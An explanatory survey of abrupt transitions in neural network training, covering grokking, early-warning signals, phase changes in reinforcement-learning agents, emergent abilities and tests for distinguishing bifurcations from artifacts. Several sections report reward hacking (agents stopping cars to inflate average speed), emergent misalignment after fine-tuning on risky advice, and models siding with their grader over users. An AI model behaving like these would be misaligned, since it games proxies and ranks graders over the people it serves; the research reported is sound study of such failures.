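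Grokking occurs just below this value, where the overfitted solution is only weakly unstable. Let $\delta = 1 - 2d/N$ be the distance from the critical point. In a simplified version with two training points and strong noise, $s$ quickly rises to about $\ln(1/\delta)$, while $|b|$ grows only as the logarithm of time. $|b|$ therefore takes a time of about $1/\delta^2$ to reach twice $s$. If $\delta$ is ten times smaller, this takes about 100 times longer.

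The ratio $d/N$ is fixed during each run, so training never crosses the critical point. The general solution is the attractor from the start, and the overfitted solution only delays the approach to it. An observer who stopped training during the delay would misidentify the learning process's effective goal, even though no bifurcation was about to change that goal.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in other networks also happens near critical points, but their proof covers only linear classifiers. A competing explanation is that noise carries the weights out of a metastable state, which would be a basin crossing.

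### Which transitions slowing can reveal

Critical slowing down could warn developers of some abrupt changes but not others. In physics, a *second-order* transition corresponds to a soft loss of stability, as in a supercritical pitchfork, so recovery slows beforehand. In a *first-order* transition, two separate states both remain stable, but the favored one changes. For the ball in the valley, this happens when the tilt passes through zero and the other hollow becomes deeper. The eigenvalue at both floors is then −2, so if noise carries the ball across at that point, its recovery will not have slowed beforehand. Recovery slows only if the ball stays in the shallower hollow until the tilt is close to the fold at 0.385.

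In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer proposed the spectral heat capacity as a signal for second-order transitions. It is based on how strongly the losses on a fixed set of probe examples fluctuate together over a sliding window of training steps, and it rises when a few shared directions begin to dominate those fluctuations. They proved that it gives early warning of these transitions through critical slowing down.

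They tested it on deep linear networks, on grokking, on the formation of *induction heads* (circuits that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time), and on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more broadly. Researchers already expected a transition in all of these settings. The study gives no false-alarm rate or lead time, according to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Losses can also start to move together when a network learns a skill gradually, so runs with gradual learning would be a useful test.

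### An indicator that rises before grokking

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a different signal, the *commutator defect*. To measure it, Xu compares the weights after one training step on batch A and then one on batch B with the weights after the same steps in the opposite order. The defect is the difference divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero if the order does not matter, and it grows when the loss landscape's curvature makes one step change the effect of the next. A defect above both 20 and ten times its early level counts as a warning.

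Xu trained 13 small transformers on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of them grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of these and never went off in the twelfth. At the lowest learning rate, the alarm went off at step 3,000 and grokking came at step 115,000.

The alarm consistently comes before grokking, but its timing does not show when grokking will occur. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that the lead time closely follows a power of the total time to grokking. Much of that fit is automatic, because the alarm usually comes so early that the lead time is most of the total.

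Xu's check for false alarms is weak. A false alarm is one that goes off in a run that never groks, so the check should count alarms in the six control runs, which were trained without weight decay. The study instead reports no false positives because none of those runs grokked. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that never grokked, which suggests that a tenfold threshold could produce false alarms.

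Interventions provide better evidence that the signal is related to the cause of grokking. Noise that increased the defect made SCAN networks grok about 32% sooner, while suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking. In modular arithmetic, increasing the defect made no difference.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) sets an explicit threshold, false-positive rate and lead time for another grokking signal. That signal rises around the transition in a transformer learning modular addition.

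### Runs in which the ability cannot appear

Howe tested for false alarms more directly, by training networks that could not acquire the ability to continue repeated sequences with an induction head. The warning sign was an earlier component that attends to the previous token. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed, this component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. The order in which the runs developed the component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired the ability. Ranking the runs by when their training loss crossed a threshold, chosen with hindsight, worked equally well, but the crossing came only 50 steps before the ability.

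The first set of controls included ten networks whose training data contained no repetition and five that had too few layers to form an induction head. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. With this language, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not form an induction head. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early behavioral sign.

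The final rule produced no false alarms in 33 controls, but if the controls are treated as a single random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Howe also tried a spectral signal for grokking that needed no labels. It appeared to give 34,200 steps' warning, but in a confirmation test it produced false alarms and turned out to detect mostly the experimenter's own interventions.

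This forecast relies on knowing in advance which component an induction head needs, rather than on critical slowing down. Researchers don't have that knowledge for most abilities.

### What small models leave open

Xu's networks had between about 150,000 and 1.5 million weights, and Howe's had two layers and learned artificial languages. Howe also examined checkpoints from seven training runs of public language models in three families, and found that the previous-token component came first in each family. But five of these runs, all from the Pythia family, used the same batch and context sizes and acquired the ability at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they could not show whether the signal predicts differences between individual runs.

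Developers of very large models have a harder problem because they usually have only one full-scale run and no matching run in which the ability cannot form. Howe suggests building a collection of such blocked runs, which is possible in principle at any scale. Changes in settings would still require new tests, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between warning and ability, although the warning still came at roughly the same fraction of the total time.

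Most of these signals also concern a model gaining an ability, not losing or replacing an effective goal. Emergent misalignment is the exception, but a signal in the training losses would not show whether the model had begun to pursue a different goal or had only become worse at pursuing its old one.

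## Agents whose pursued target changes abruptly

Two networks can reach the same training loss while steering toward different outcomes. To detect a change in a system's effective goal, an experimenter therefore has to record where the system ends up. Most experiments that do this use *reinforcement learning*, in which a network chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. The network's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

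### Larger networks that stop merging

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed substitutes for the true reward, called *proxies*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They scored the agents on the true reward and varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, three in traffic and one in the pandemic task, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

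In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favored short commutes, but the proxy favored a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 meters per second if nobody merges, and one merging car slows everyone, including itself, to 28. Stopping that car on the ramp raises the average speed of all 21 cars from 28 to 28.6, but the stopped car's commute never ends.

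Whether the target changed depends on what the observer records, as it did with the finger movements. An observer who recorded the cars' destination would see it change from the highway to a standstill. But training rewarded average speed at every network size, and stopping was a better way to increase it.

In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but would have been unpopular. Greater ability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start.

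Pan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each network size in these comparisons, so they did not follow any single system through a threshold. Changing the size also changes the number of weights, and therefore the state space of the learning process. The results are good evidence that developers cannot safely extrapolate from a small agent's behavior to a larger one's, but they do not show an attractor losing its stability. The researchers did vary training time in Riverraid, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then fell, but none of the four sudden drops comes from that test.

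### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed individual agents throughout training. Each agent controls a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 11 by 11 cells for the mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns $\gamma^{T-1}$ if it reaches the cheese on move $T$. Because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, shorter paths earn more. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

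With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, training typically passed through three phases. The policy stayed nearly constant for a long time within each phase and changed rapidly between phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, with equal probability | 30 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
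| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 328 |

In phase 2 the mouse never moves down or right, so it finds the cheese only if the cheese is neither below it nor to its right. With random placement, that is true of 29% of starting positions. From the others, the mouse goes to the corner and stays there until the episode ends. The corner is an effective goal because the mouse heads there from many starting points and would return if moved. In phase 3 the effective goal is the cheese. If an evaluator always put the cheese in the corner, the two phases would look identical and earn the same reward.

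The training mix determines whether the change happens. With $\alpha = 0$, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and the agent keeps going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. With $\alpha = 1$, the corner has no special role and the intermediate phases do not appear. Values in between do not always produce phase 2; with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

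### A switch in which solution is preferred

Elliott and colleagues explain the phases with *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models such as neural networks. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that spreads probability over all possible weights $w$. After $n$ episodes, the probability of $w$ is proportional to

$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

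where $\varphi$ is the starting distribution and $G_n$ is the estimated *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward.

The total probability near a solution depends on its regret and on how many neighboring weights do almost as well. The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, the complexity in the table above, measures the second factor. A simple solution has a small $\lambda$ and many nearly equivalent neighbors. Up to smaller terms, the probability near a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, with

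$$F = nG_n + \lambda\ln n.$$

Suppose that a simple solution has a regret higher by $\delta G$, and that a better solution has a complexity higher by $\delta\lambda$. The regret term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only as its logarithm, so the learner prefers the simple solution at first and the better one later. The two are equally probable at the critical number of episodes $n^*$, where

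$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

If $\delta\lambda = 10$ and $\delta G = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 200 and $n^*$ is about 1,460. If there are only these two solutions, the probability moves from one to the other quickly:

| Episodes | Probability of the better solution |
|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0.1% |
| 1,400 | 8% |
| 1,500 | 87% |
| 1,600 | 99.8% |

In this *Bayesian phase transition*, the preferred solution changes at $n^*$. Both solutions are minima of the regret before and after $n^*$, so neither loses its local stability, and the formula contains no curvature or eigenvalue that reaches zero. The switch is therefore first-order, like the one in the valley when the tilt passes through zero, and recovery from small disturbances need not slow down beforehand.

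Unlike the ideal learner, a network in training has only one set of weights at a time, so it has to move from one solution to the other. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between the two kinds of learning is still an open problem. If the corner-seeking policy is a local minimum, gradient descent with small steps can leave it only with noise. If it is a saddle point, training will leave it even without noise after a long plateau, as the two-weight network did. The observed sequence of plateaus and drops fits either explanation.

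The theory also predicts, more specifically, that complexity should rise each time the regret drops. It rose by about 96 on average at the first change and 203 at the second. This supports the theory, but other explanations would also predict a rise, because a policy that uses the cheese's position is more intricate than one that ignores it.

Agents took longer to reach phase 2 when $\gamma$ was closer to 1, which also fits a Bayesian phase transition. Arriving on move 20 instead of move 10 reduces the reward by 0.20 at $\gamma = 0.97$ but by only 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Wandering toward the corner therefore loses less reward at the higher value, so $\delta G$ is smaller and $n^*$ is larger. But a smaller difference in reward also produces a smaller gradient, which would slow learning with or without a Bayesian phase transition.

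A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), measured how the complexity of each part of the network responds when a given starting position becomes slightly more common. Experiments that changed the training distribution showed that the starting positions that stood out in phase 1 help cause the later switch from phase 2 to phase 3. Late in phase 3, the network kept reorganizing and simplifying while its policy stayed almost fixed. The network can therefore change substantially inside without changing its effective goal, so an internal signal alone would not prove that the goal had moved.

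An agent's earlier training can also affect what it pursues later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They compared agents with different training histories, whereas the gridworld study follows one target replacing another within a single run.

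### Back and forth between risky and safe advice

If a change of target is a fold bifurcation, reversing the training should not undo it at the same point. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such hysteresis in emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence, starting and ending with safe advice. Both datasets contained answers to the same 6,000 questions.

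At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misaligned answers is less precise than the 400 answers make it look, because an oddity in one of only eight questions can shift it noticeably.

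The first results suggested strong hysteresis. Risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples reversed this, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect, apparently because the model had become resistant.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The first result is therefore little evidence of how stable the model's aims were, because it depended on answer length.

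Rao and colleagues also tried to reproduce a sudden change in the weights, which Turner and colleagues reported in 2025. Both teams trained a small *adapter*, a set of added weights, and left the original model unchanged. To detect a turn in the adapter's path through weight space, they measured the angle between two displacements from its current position, one to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The cosine of this angle is $-1$ on a straight path and $+1$ if the path doubles back. Rao and colleagues found a spike in the cosine near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the cosine had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

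Emergent misalignment itself did reproduce. Rao and colleagues' evidence against a stable internal transition comes mainly from one model and one kind of measurement, so a transition could still exist elsewhere in the network. Switching datasets also changes the loss landscape all at once, so locating a threshold would require changing the proportion of risky advice gradually and letting the model settle at each value.

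### When reward-seeking takes over

A *reward-seeking* model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. During training it can behave exactly like a model that does the task, but the two may differ when the grader is absent or rewards something other than the task. In 2026, researchers began to model when training should favor reward-seeking.

The simplest account comes from evolutionary biology. Let $p$ be the share of a model's outputs that have some trait, and let $s$ be the amount by which their average reward exceeds that of the other outputs. The *Price equation* relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success, which here gives

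$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p).$$

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a constructed example where reward depended on an action's quality and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait that no output had could not spread.

Even a constant advantage $s$ can look like a sudden takeover. The trait takes about $4.6/s$ to grow from 0.01% to 1% of outputs, the same time again to reach 50%, and the same again to reach 99%. A developer who read 100 outputs at a time would probably miss the trait for most of the first period. No bifurcation occurs, because the trait's odds grow at the same exponential rate throughout.

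The toy model in the post *Physics of RL* adds competition between two ways of earning reward. The model under training can reason about reward or rely on habits specific to each task, and either approach can eventually earn the maximum reward. Each approach improves faster the more it is used, and what the model learns in one environment can transfer to others.

A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that reward-seeking always earns full reward, that a tendency toward it carries over completely between $N$ environments, and that task-specific skill does not carry over. Let $g$ be the reward that task-specific reasoning still misses in each environment, and let $a$ be its learning rate. If training adjusts the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by following the gradient of reward, then

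$$\frac{dz}{dt} = N\,p(1-p)\,g, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -a(1-p)\,g.$$

This is a race in which reward-seeking spreads only while task-specific skill is still incomplete. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating until $g$ reaches zero gives the final share $p$ in terms of the initial share $p_0$ and the initial gap $g_0$:

$$\frac1{p_0} - \frac1p + \ln\frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)} = \frac{N g_0}{a}.$$

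When $p_0 = 1\%$ and $g_0 = a$, reward-seeking ends at about 2% of outputs with 50 environments, 10% with 92, 55% with 103 and 92% with 106. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to take over. The fuller model has a similar scaling law, with the critical number of environments plotted against the initial probability falling close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

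In this simplified case the takeover is steep but smooth, and the final mixture is not an attractor. Once task-specific skill is perfect, both kinds of reasoning earn the same reward, so $p$ does not return to its previous value if something else changes it. A commenter on the post suggests including a penalty for skill. If reward-seeking reached the same performance with a smaller penalty, it would win no matter how rare it was at first. A small penalty could therefore change the set of stable outcomes, as weight decay did in the two-weight network.

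The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that outputs fall strictly into two kinds and that neither skill transfers to the other. Its author says in the comments that reward-seeking is not the same as bad behavior, because a reward-seeker could behave well outside training if it asked what a good grader would want.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows how a model's starting point can affect training through "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several training pipelines. Arguments about traits have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements would let researchers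 compare and test them.

The evidence from large models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else, then observed which side it took. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect. That counts against the idea that any such training produces reward-seekers, but it does not refute the o3 result, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

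The o3 study calls reward-seeking a "natural attractor" as reinforcement learning scales. Its four checkpoints can show a trend, but they can't show where a threshold lies or whether reward-seeking is an attractor, a state that training returns to. To test for an attractor, researchers could train reward-seeking out of a late checkpoint, resume the original reinforcement learning and see whether it comes back.

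### Fixed weights and a changing context

After training, an agent's weights stay fixed, but a change in input alone can change where it ends up. Suppose a mouse in phase 2 starts in the bottom row. If the cheese is directly above the mouse, the mouse goes up and reaches it. If the cheese is one column further right, the mouse misses it and ends in the corner. The cheese still attracts the mouse from every cell below it, but the mouse's starting cell is no longer in the cheese's basin, so the outcome changes abruptly without any loss of stability.

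In a conversation with a language model, the context changes at every turn, and the model's own answers become part of it. If the model has a constant 2% chance of breaking an instruction at each turn, it will do so within 20 turns in about a third of conversations, often after a long period of obedience. If an observer records only whether each answer obeys, the record before the first violation has no variance. Sudden violations without rising variance are therefore compatible with either a constant risk or one that has been growing for many turns.

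An experimenter can measure the risk of a violation directly by stopping the conversation at a given turn and sampling many answers from the same context. This takes a large sample when violations are rare. If the risk rises from 0.5% to 2%, the expected number of violations in 1,000 answers rises from 5 to 20, but in 100 answers it rises only from 0.5 to 2.

Earlier answers may also influence later ones. Suppose the chance of a violation is 2% after an obedient answer but 90% after a violation. The model then obeys for an average of 50 turns at a time and disobeys for an average of 10, switching abruptly in both directions. These switches are basin crossings caused by chance, since the probabilities never change. A bifurcation would require the growing context to weaken obedience until the model no longer returned to it. An experimenter could test for this by replacing the first violation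 with an obedient answer and letting the conversation continue. If the model then obeys for about as long as it did before, obedience is still an attractor.

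## Telling a bifurcation from other causes of abrupt change

Smooth processes can produce changes that look like bifurcations, such as a test score that stays flat as models grow and then rises sharply, or a trait that suddenly spreads through a model's answers.

### Two jumps without a bifurcation

If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{50}$.

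| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the success rate rises more than a hundredfold. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model at 0.90 has a 60% chance of scoring zero and looking completely incapable. The jump is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, but it is not evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

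A trait with a constant advantage, such as reward-seeking in the previous section's simplest account, can also seem to take over suddenly. If the trait starts in one in a million of a model's outputs and its odds grow at a rate of 0.01 per training step, it takes about 1,380 steps to reach half of all outputs, but only about 440 steps to climb from 10% to 90%. A share of zero is unstable from the start and complete takeover is the only attractor throughout, so no bifurcation occurs. One would occur only if the advantage changed sign.

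The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, so a developer could predict the takeover early. The share goes from 1% to 2% in about 70 steps, and by extending the line from there, the developer could predict that the share would reach 50% about 390 steps later.

The shape of the curve is weaker evidence. *Physics of RL* proposes checking whether reward-seeking rises roughly as a *sigmoid*, the S-shaped curve that this kind of growth produces, but other mechanisms produce sigmoids too. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* successfully fits a sigmoid in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities of language models, and connects the curve to three theories, one of which is that noise carries training over a barrier.

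### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how answers were scored. Their explanation works like the 50-step calculation, with tokens in place of steps. Even if accuracy per token improves smoothly, the chance of getting a whole answer right can rise sharply.

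"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt, using arithmetic problems and four GPT-3 models. The share of exactly right answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, though that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those metrics. As a more direct test, the paper rescored tasks on which the LaMDA models had shown jumps, using a continuous measure of the probability the models gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

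Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that all emergence is an artifact, and later studies found cases that their explanation does not cover. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four, which test exam questions and math problems, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam benchmarks, the probability that the models assigned to the correct choice had the same threshold.

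Below the threshold, these scores climbed gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. A soft loss of stability also produces a bend, as when a population without immigrants starts to grow once its growth rate becomes positive. But Du and colleagues did not test whether anything lost stability at 2.2.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which likelihood-based measures made performance on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computing power. One of the five was MMLU, an exam benchmark on which Du and colleagues found the threshold. The two results are compatible because a threshold can be predictable.

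Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found abrupt changes within single training runs. They gave small Pythia language models a sequence that had begun to repeat and recorded the probability of the correct next token. The probability stayed very small, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one gave it most of the ability.

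All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, but logistic growth could. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and the trait in the earlier example would go from 10% to 90% in fewer than 500 steps.

A new measure meant to avoid making smooth change look abrupt can also have that effect itself. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model to write one character at a time and found a transition in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. One of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are, so this count can rise abruptly while accuracy per letter improves smoothly.

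*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when the measure is continuous. It recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes that come before the jump.

### Harmful data and the threshold of a test

Where a threshold lies can depend on how the experimenter looks for it. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two small Llama models on medical advice, with bad advice making up between 5% and 100% of the examples. The researcher measured how far the models' internal activations had moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations had already moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they had moved 45% as far.

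Behavioral tests showed much less. When the models answered 400 open-ended questions, AI judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose. With prompts optimized for detection, they did so at a 50% dose.

Better prompts moved the threshold, so at least part of it came from the test rather than the models. But the activations do not show that the models were already misaligned at 5%, because some of the shift in activations could reflect harmless differences between the two kinds of text. The researcher could estimate that part by comparing two models trained on different sets of good advice.

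### Averages that hide two groups

Whether and when a network acquires an ability can depend on chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that the repetition ability appeared at widely varying times among ten Pythia models of the same size that differed only in random seed. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that the time models took to learn hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds.

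If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% at different times, their average climbs in ten small steps and looks gradual. An average of 50% could mean that every run is at 50%, or that half the runs are at 100% and the other half are at 0%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a sudden improvement at a size that depended on the random seeds. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure.

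Their experiment with a pretrained model comes closer to a bifurcation diagram because they varied the training data and kept the network's size fixed. They randomized the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0%, because they did not answer in the required format |
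| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% (chance) or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

A pair of folds would produce this pattern of one outcome at low settings, two in the middle and one at high settings. But training was short, and the models in the low group may only have been slower to learn the format. Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. One would keep training the low group at 10% to see whether it catches up. The other would move successful models to 5% and check at what share of MMLU questions they lose the format.

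### What each explanation predicts

Seven tests can distinguish the main explanations for an abrupt change. The table assumes that the system starts near an attractor and that noise is weak, except where noise causes the change.

| Test | Fold | Soft loss of stability | Basin crossing | Rate-induced tipping | Switch of preferred solution | Metric artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the parameter slowly forward and back | Jumps at two different settings, or never returns | Same curve both ways | Jumps at settings that vary between repeats | No jump | Jumps near one setting if noise has time to act | Same curve both ways |
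| Start from both sides at the same setting | Two outcomes near the fold | One outcome, or equivalent ones if the system is symmetric | Two outcomes until noise mixes them | Old attractor still holds nearby states | Same outcome after a long enough wait | One outcome |
| Give small pushes | Recovery slows before the jump | Recovery slows before the bend | Recovery need not slow | Recovery need not slow at fixed settings | Recovery need not slow | Recovery need not slow |
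| Vary the rate of change | Slower sweeps jump closer to a fixed setting | Slower sweeps remove any apparent jump | Slower sweeps allow earlier jumps | Jump needs a fast enough change | Slower sweeps bring the two jumps together | Jump stays at the same setting |
| Reduce the noise | Jump remains | Bend remains | Jumps become rare | Jump remains | System stays longer in the old solution | Jump remains |
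| Use a continuous measure | Jump remains | Bend without a jump | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump disappears |
| Plot separate runs | Jumps near the same setting | Bends near the same setting | Jumps at scattered times | Similar results at the same rate and start | Switches at scattered times around one setting | Similar gradual curves on the continuous measure |

No single row is enough to identify the cause. Five of the six explanations predict a jump in the raw score that persists after a large reduction in noise or a change of measure. The exceptions in earlier sections also apply. For example, a fractal basin boundary can make the result of rate-induced tipping change unpredictably from one rate to the next.

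A sweep can produce false hysteresis because the system lags behind its attractor in both directions. Repeating the sweep more slowly reduces the lag but doesn't remove true hysteresis. In the tilted valley, the gap between the two jumps is about 0.81 when the tilt changes at a rate of 0.001 and 0.78 at 0.0001, and it never falls below 0.77. In a valley with a single hollow ($\dot x = h - x - x^3$), the ball crosses zero at slightly different tilts in the two directions, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.002 to 0.0002 at the same two rates.

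A basin crossing and a switch of preferred solution can look identical in a single run, because noise moves the system from one solution to the other in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter could start many runs in each solution at several parameter settings and count the crossings in each direction. If the preferred solution switches, crossings into the new one should become more frequent than crossings back as the parameter passes the critical value.

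Logistic growth needs a different test because no parameter changes. If the developer removes most of the trait when its share is 10%, leaving 1%, and then resumes the same training, the share returns to 10% in about 240 steps. A trait that had needed a rare disturbance to become established could take much longer to return.

### Applying the tests to large models

Continuous measures take the least effort because they require only saved checkpoints and the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Saving checkpoints more often around a jump would also show whether the log-odds rise in a straight line.

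Starting from both sides is practical when the suspected change happens in fine-tuning. Researchers could take one model that behaves well and one that behaves badly, then train both on the same mixture of data. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) gives a small example from outside language modeling. Its networks reconstructed flames from laser measurements, and the parameter was a training setting called $\gamma$. Networks that started with $\gamma$ 100 times too low or too high switched to a common value halfway through training. They soon followed the same path as networks that had used that value throughout, so there was no hysteresis.

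In experiments on language models, the two datasets must differ only in the property under study. Rao and colleagues' reversal experiments showed apparent hysteresis, but it came largely from the length of the answers.

Many short runs can replace one slow sweep if experimenters can set the starting state. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) does this for the tilted valley. It uses 51 starting positions at each of 51 tilts and follows each run for 0.25 units of time. For a fine-tuned model, the starting states could be checkpoints or mixtures of two sets of adapter weights, but a few dozen would cover very little of a space with millions of dimensions.

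The effect of a disturbance is harder to interpret during training because the weights are usually still changing. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes an experiment that disturbed copies of small networks as they learned to generalize. On one task, the effect varied greatly among 30 seeds. In some runs, many disturbed copies had not reached 95% test accuracy when the experiment ended. Those copies may have entered another basin or only needed more time.

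Rate and noise are hard to vary separately. Raising the learning rate moves the weights faster, increases the noise from random batches, and lowers the sharpness at which a minimum loses stability. Changing the batch size affects the noise more directly, but Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches also keep the sharpness lower. If a jump disappears after either change, there are still several possible explanations.

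Repeating the whole training run takes the most compute of any test, but it is practical for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia collection, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. If one run in five ends in a minority outcome, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will show it, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A developer with only one full-scale run could instead return to a checkpoint saved before the jump and retrain from there several times, changing the order of the data each time. If the jump came at widely different times, chance would be affecting its timing. If it came at the same time in every repeat, the outcome could still have depended on something that happened before the checkpoint.

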